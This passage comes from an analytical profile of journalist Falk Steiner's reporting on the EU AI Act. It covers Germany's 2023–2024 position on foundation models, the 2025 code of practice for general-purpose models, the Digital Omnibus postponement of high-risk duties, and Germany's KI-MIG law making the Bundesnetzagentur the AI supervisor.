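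At the time, the threshold covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, but no known European model. This supports the argument in Table.Media's opinion piece of 13 December, *Base model regulation in the AI Act* (2023), that two tiers would help European start-ups and do no harm to companies such as Aleph Alpha. Bitkom (2023), the German digital industry association, said however that the compromise went too far on generative AI and left companies with a regulatory millstone.

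The three governments lost on their main demand, because the law contains binding duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. Table.Media's *Political agreement on the AI Act* (2023) reports only that the law regulates some things differently from what Berlin wanted. The governments' idea of a code survived in a different role. Their joint paper proposed a code in place of legislation, whereas under the compromise, codes of practice help providers meet their legal duties until technical standards exist. The code that followed in 2025 is voluntary, but providers must meet the legal duties whether or not they sign it.

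### Germany hesitates, then agrees

The deal still needed the member states' approval. Visser reported that in January 2024 nobody knew how the German government would vote, and that the members of the European Parliament from the FDP, Wissing's party, rejected the compromise.

Even companies with complaints about the law began to worry that it might fail. On 26 January, KI Bundesverband (2024), the German AI industry association, criticised the law's definition of AI but asked whether the law's collapse might do more damage. A delay could mean months of uncertainty for companies that wanted to use AI products, because European elections were coming in June and a new Commission would follow. On 25 January, an expert at a press briefing by Science Media Center Germany (2024) said that the three countries' "fundamental opposition" had very probably failed, and welcomed this. The expert considered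 the rules for foundation models narrow and fairly proportionate, and thought the law as a whole was far from perfect but better than none.

On 30 January the newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Wissing had given up his opposition. According to IAPP's *EU countries vote unanimously to approve AI Act*, his spokesman said the ministry had asked the Commission to clarify that the law did not apply to AI in medical devices. Taken literally, the request is puzzling, because the adopted law classes many AI-based medical devices as high-risk. The ministry may have wanted something narrower, such as relief from duplicate checks under medical device law. The reported concession did not concern foundation models, the issue over which Germany had helped to stall the talks in November.

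The member states' ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February. Italy and Austria had expressed doubts beforehand, and Austria sent the other governments a statement about data protection, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. Whether Steiner wrote about Germany's change of course is unconfirmed. When Parliament passed the AI Act on 13 March, Steiner reported on the European Media Freedom Act, another law from the same session.

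## The code of practice, calls for delay and German supervision, 2024 to 2026

The last article confirmed as Steiner's is dated 24 April 2024, six weeks after Parliament passed the AI Act. Steiner's views on the code of practice for general-purpose models, the delay to the high-risk rules and Germany's choice of AI supervisor are unknown. The articles on these subjects are unsigned or by other journalists.

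### The last signed articles

The archive lists thirty items by Steiner from 25 January to 24 April 2024, and again none are about the AI Act. Seven are about TikTok and four about refugees and asylum. On 16 February, Steiner reported that the EU would let providers keep searching voluntarily for child abuse images until 2026, after Parliament had "torn to shreds" Johansson's plan for compulsory searches.

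The last few items cover a dispute over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people in France and Spain for using it. On Monday 22 April the Commission threatened TikTok's owner, ByteDance, with coercive measures under the DSA because it thought the app did too little to protect children from addiction. TikTok handed over its overdue risk assessment on Tuesday, and on Wednesday Steiner reported that the company was suspending the rewards. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services and lets the Commission check the assessments. The AI Act takes a similar approach to the most capable AI models, but the Commission could not fine their providers until August 2026.

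### Unsigned articles at heise

The later article most likely to be by Steiner is heise online's *AI regulation*, a July 2025 report on the code of practice. The subject fits, but the only credit in the stored copy is the initials "nie" at the end. Such initials often belong to the editor who handled the piece, so they don't show whether Steiner wrote it.

An essay on whether Germany needs a digital ministry, published in heise online's weekend series *Missing Link* before the federal election of February 2025, includes a photo of the Reichstag credited to Falk Steiner. Reporters often supply pictures for their own articles, so he is a plausible author, but the text doesn't name one. The open part of Table.Media's *Code of Conduct for companies under the AI Act now available* (2025) doesn't name an author either, so the judgements in these articles can't be attributed to Steiner.

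### What the code asks of providers

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to deal with systemic risks, but gives little detail on how. According to heise, the models and their problems were too varied to cover in the legal text, so the legislators left the details to a code of practice. Independent experts wrote it for the Commission, with more than 1,400 participants from companies, universities, civil society and rights holders, according to Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. heise called this a few weeks late, but it was nearly ten weeks after the AI Act's date of 2 May.

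The code has three chapters. For the first, on transparency, providers fill in a form on how they made the model, with what data and at what cost in resources. In the second, on copyright, they promise among other things not to crawl piracy sites for training data and to respect the wishes of rights holders who have opted out. (heise refers here to the "DSA Directive". It means the DSM Directive, the EU's copyright law of 2019.)

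The third chapter, on safety and security, is only for providers of models with systemic risk. Roughly, such a provider

1. writes a framework that sets out how it will handle risks and how much risk it will accept,
2. identifies the risks of each model, always including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over the model,
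3. tests the model for these risks, normally with independent outside evaluators as well,
4. reduces the risks to the level it has defined as acceptable and reports on this to the AI Office, and
5. watches for serious incidents after release and reports them.

heise gives a much longer list of conceivable risks, from faked nude images to bad health advice and chatbots that radicalise people. A provider may have to consider some of these, but the code doesn't make them compulsory for every model. The article also leaves out loss of control, one of the four risks that are compulsory.

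While the code was still a draft, lobbyists pressed for opposing changes. In an entry in the Bundestag's lobbying register, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked for compulsory checks by qualified and independent third parties. It got most of this, as the code lets a provider do without outside evaluators only if its model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. *AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the same register, warned that the drafts conflicted in places with the AI Act and could seriously damage Europe's competitiveness.

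The industry association Bitkom (2025) was milder about the final version. It saw a chance for legal certainty and found the text simpler and closer to the law than the first drafts, but still wanted changes to the broad and vague testing duties. heise mostly reports the criticism, quoting Susanne Dehmel of Bitkom's management board, who objected that providers must always look out for new risks, including social risks for which there are hardly any established methods. Dehmel has a point about social risks, because two competent evaluators could easily disagree on whether a model harms public debate. But a duty to look only for known risks would help little with models that gain new abilities with every release.

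### Voluntary, and no immunity

heise pointed out that signing the voluntary code doesn't protect a company from prosecution if its measures later prove inadequate. That is correct. A signatory follows a route the Commission has accepted, while other providers have to show in their own way that they comply. The AI Act also tells the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, so a signature is worth a little more than the show of good faith that heise describes.

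heise expected some providers to sign. By the beginning of August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had done so, and so had Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two companies that Paris and Berlin had tried to shield from binding rules in 2023. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. One missing document also appeared quickly. On 18 July the Commission published guidelines on what counts as a general-purpose model, with 10^23 training operations as a rough lower limit, a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk.

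The legal duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, while providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. heise wrote that companies had nothing to fear for the time being, because sanctions could not start before August 2026. This was right about fines, but companies that ignored the rules in the first year were still breaking the law.

### How the forecast on postponement held up

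In the summer of 2025, several governments and companies wanted to delay parts of the AI Act. heise judged that the code of practice had made a general postponement even less likely, and that at best individual rules due later might be discussed again.

Four months later, on 19 November, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament and Council agreed on it in May 2026, and Parliament approved the result at its 15 to 18 June session, according to the Rat der Europäischen Union's *Ergebnis der ersten Lesung des Europäischen Parlaments* (2026). They had to change the law before 2 August, when the high-risk duties would otherwise have started. The main dates changed as follows.

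| Rules | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | 2 February 2025 | No change |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Fines for providers of these models | 2 August 2026 | No change |
| Openness about chatbots and AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | No change, except a few extra months for existing generators to mark their output |
| High-risk systems in listed areas, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
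| High-risk systems in products such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The legislators even added a ban, on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

The forecast was literally right, since there was no general postponement and the rules that the code supports stayed in place. But the word "individual" understates how much was postponed, because most of the AI Act is about high-risk systems. A reader who took the article as a sign that the August 2026 date for these systems was fairly safe would have planned for the wrong year.

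### Was the delay justified?

The best argument for delay was the lack of technical standards. The AI Act requires a high-risk system to have, for example, an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A standard would specify how the maker of recruitment software should measure accuracy and what it should document, and a company that followed the standard could presume it met the law. The European standards bodies had fallen well behind schedule. Without standards, each company would have had to interpret the law by itself, which is harder for a firm with twenty employees than for SAP.

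The Commission first wanted the duties to start once standards were available, or by a set date at the latest. Parliament and Council chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around these, but if the standards are late again, the same argument for delay will come up again in 2027.

Manufacturers also complained of double regulation. When the German cabinet adopted its AI supervision bill in February 2026, Sarah Bäumchen of ZVEI, the association of the electrical and digital industry, told heise online that the EU's rules on machinery and medical devices already covered the safety of AI. Bäumchen wanted such products taken out of the AI Act altogether. The complaint is partly exaggerated, since the AI Act already let manufacturers check both sets of requirements in a single procedure, though they still had to meet both.

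The industry got some of what it wanted. The Commission had proposed amending the AI Act and a regulation on aviation safety. The final text, *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (Europäisches Parlament und Rat, 2026), also amends the Machinery Regulation, but its title does not mention the Medical Devices Regulation.

Delay mainly harms the people whom the systems assess. A rejected job applicant has to wait sixteen months longer for the AI Act's safeguards on data quality and human oversight. Some applicants will never get these safeguards for a given product, because the high-risk duties generally don't apply to systems already on the market when the duties start, unless the provider later changes the design significantly. The longer the delay, the more systems will be exempt. Public authorities get no permanent exemption, but they have until August 2030 to comply.

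According to a Verfassungsblog article of 2 September 2026, the tools German police use for automated data analysis regularly count as high-risk, and the federal and state governments are writing new rules for their use. The police could use such tools daily for years before the AI Act's duties apply to them, although constitutional and data protection law apply in the meantime.

Missing standards were a good reason to postpone the duties, but not to exempt whatever companies sell during the postponement. A delay without that exemption would have been easier to defend.

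### Germany names its supervisor a year late

In February 2024, Steiner wrote in an article about the DSA that the EU's digital regulations often need a national law before they are fully effective, above all for enforcement. The AI Act also needed one. Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, and in July the German digital ministry admitted that it would miss the deadline. The governing coalition had collapsed in November 2024, and responsibility for the act passed to the newly created ministry after the early election.

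A Green member of the Bundestag told heise that Europe had delivered on time and the German government now had to speed up. The code of practice was ten weeks late, but the demand was reasonable because the AI Act's bans already applied and no German authority had the power to enforce them.

The cabinet adopted the bill, the KI-MIG, on 11 February 2026. ntv's *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) reported its passage on 12 June, and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, cleared the way for it on 10 July, according to the TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG* (2026). The law came into force on 29 July, 361 days after the EU's deadline, compared with a delay of 87 days for Germany's DSA coordinator.

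The law gives the Bundesnetzagentur three roles. It coordinates and advises the other authorities, supervises AI systems on the market, and acts as "notifying authority", approving the bodies that test certain high-risk systems. Schäfer notes in *Bundesnetzagentur* that it is also supposed to promote innovation. This can conflict with its supervisory role when a promising start-up breaks the rules.

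At a Science Media Center briefing on the draft, law professor Philipp Hacker welcomed the attempt to create a one-stop shop for companies, covering the bans, the high-risk rules and the transparency duties. The Commission remains responsible for supervising general-purpose models. The TÜV-Verband, whose members test products, also welcomed the concentration of tasks.

It is only partly a one-stop shop, because the financial supervisor BaFin, the cartel office, the cybersecurity agency BSI and the data protection authorities all keep a role. Bitkom's *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026) pointed to Germany's complicated structure of authorities, spread across the federal government, the states and individual industries. A bank that uses AI to assess borrowers may deal with BaFin over the AI Act and with a state data protection authority over the same customers' data.

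### The data protection authorities' claim

Germany's federal and state data protection authorities had wanted to be the sole supervisors of AI, and their European colleagues supported them. Data protection authorities already check how companies process personal data, and most AI systems used to assess people process such data. The AI Act names data protection authorities, or bodies with similar independence, as supervisors of high-risk systems in areas such as policing and migration.

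The claim also concerned the power of the states, which would have gained influence under this solution because their own data protection authorities supervise most private companies in Germany. Companies could also have faced some sixteen interpretations of the AI Act, a familiar complaint about data protection. The ministry's draft of September 2025 addressed the concern about independence by proposing a separate chamber for sensitive areas inside the Bundesnetzagentur, much as the DSA law had set up an independent body there.

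The data protection authorities remain influential, although they lost the central role. Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen*, a blog post by a data protection consultancy, argues that they usually matter more than the Bundesnetzagentur to companies that use AI. The consultancy has an interest in saying so, but its claim is supported by the fact that data protection law already applies to these companies' AI systems, while the Bundesnetzagentur cannot enforce most high-risk duties until December 2027.

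Staffing may be a bigger problem than the division of tasks. Moraht (2026) reported in *Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA): Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* (Tagesspiegel Background, 26 August) that the government planned no further posts for the agency's work on digital services and platforms. The agency had meanwhile taken on the DSA, the AI Act, the Data Act and the EU's rules on political advertising, and Moraht describes the gap between its staff and its calculated needs as huge. Steiner had asked in 2022 whether the EU's digital laws would work without proper enforcement, and for the AI Act in Germany that now depends largely on the federal budget.

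### Karsten Wildberger's digital ministry

Karsten Wildberger, a physicist and former head of the electronics retailer Ceconomy, has run the new Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation since May 2025. No signed commentary by Steiner on Wildberger's policy has turned up. heise published a podcast interview with the minister without naming the interviewer in the accompanying text. In heise online's *Federal Digital Minister*, Wildberger calls for Europe to build "digital sovereignty" over the next few years and wants to remove obstacles without encroaching on fundamental rights.

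The longest assessment is an unsigned essay from spring 2026, also in heise online's *Missing Link* series. It argues that Wildberger runs a "state product agency". He knows the technical details better than his predecessors did and has promised a digital wallet for identity documents by 2 January 2027. He is much less comfortable with questions of principle, such as how far the state may search private messages, and his responsibility for the DSA comes second to AI and the modernisation of the administration. The essay also warns that he overrides some of the ministry's internal checks, which are slow but catch problems early.

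In a parliamentary inquiry that the Bundesregierung (2026) answered on 6 May, members of the Bundestag similarly complained that the ministry had not yet become the strategic force it was meant to be. Some of this lies outside Wildberger's control. The heise essay from before the election had warned that a digital ministry would need legal powers and money, and noted that the previous government's plan for a central digital budget failed because each ministry runs its own projects. Wildberger soon met the same obstacle when Finance Minister Lars Klingbeil limited his claim on the federal IT service centre.

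On 3 September 2026, after incidents involving AI agents, Wildberger called for an international AI authority modelled on nuclear oversight, according to *Wildberger fordert globale KI-Behörde nach Vorbild der Atomaufsicht* (2026). Such an authority would go well beyond the advisory panel von der Leyen proposed three years earlier, since nuclear inspectors visit sites and check what governments declare. It would also need the consent of the United States and China, where companies develop most of the leading models.
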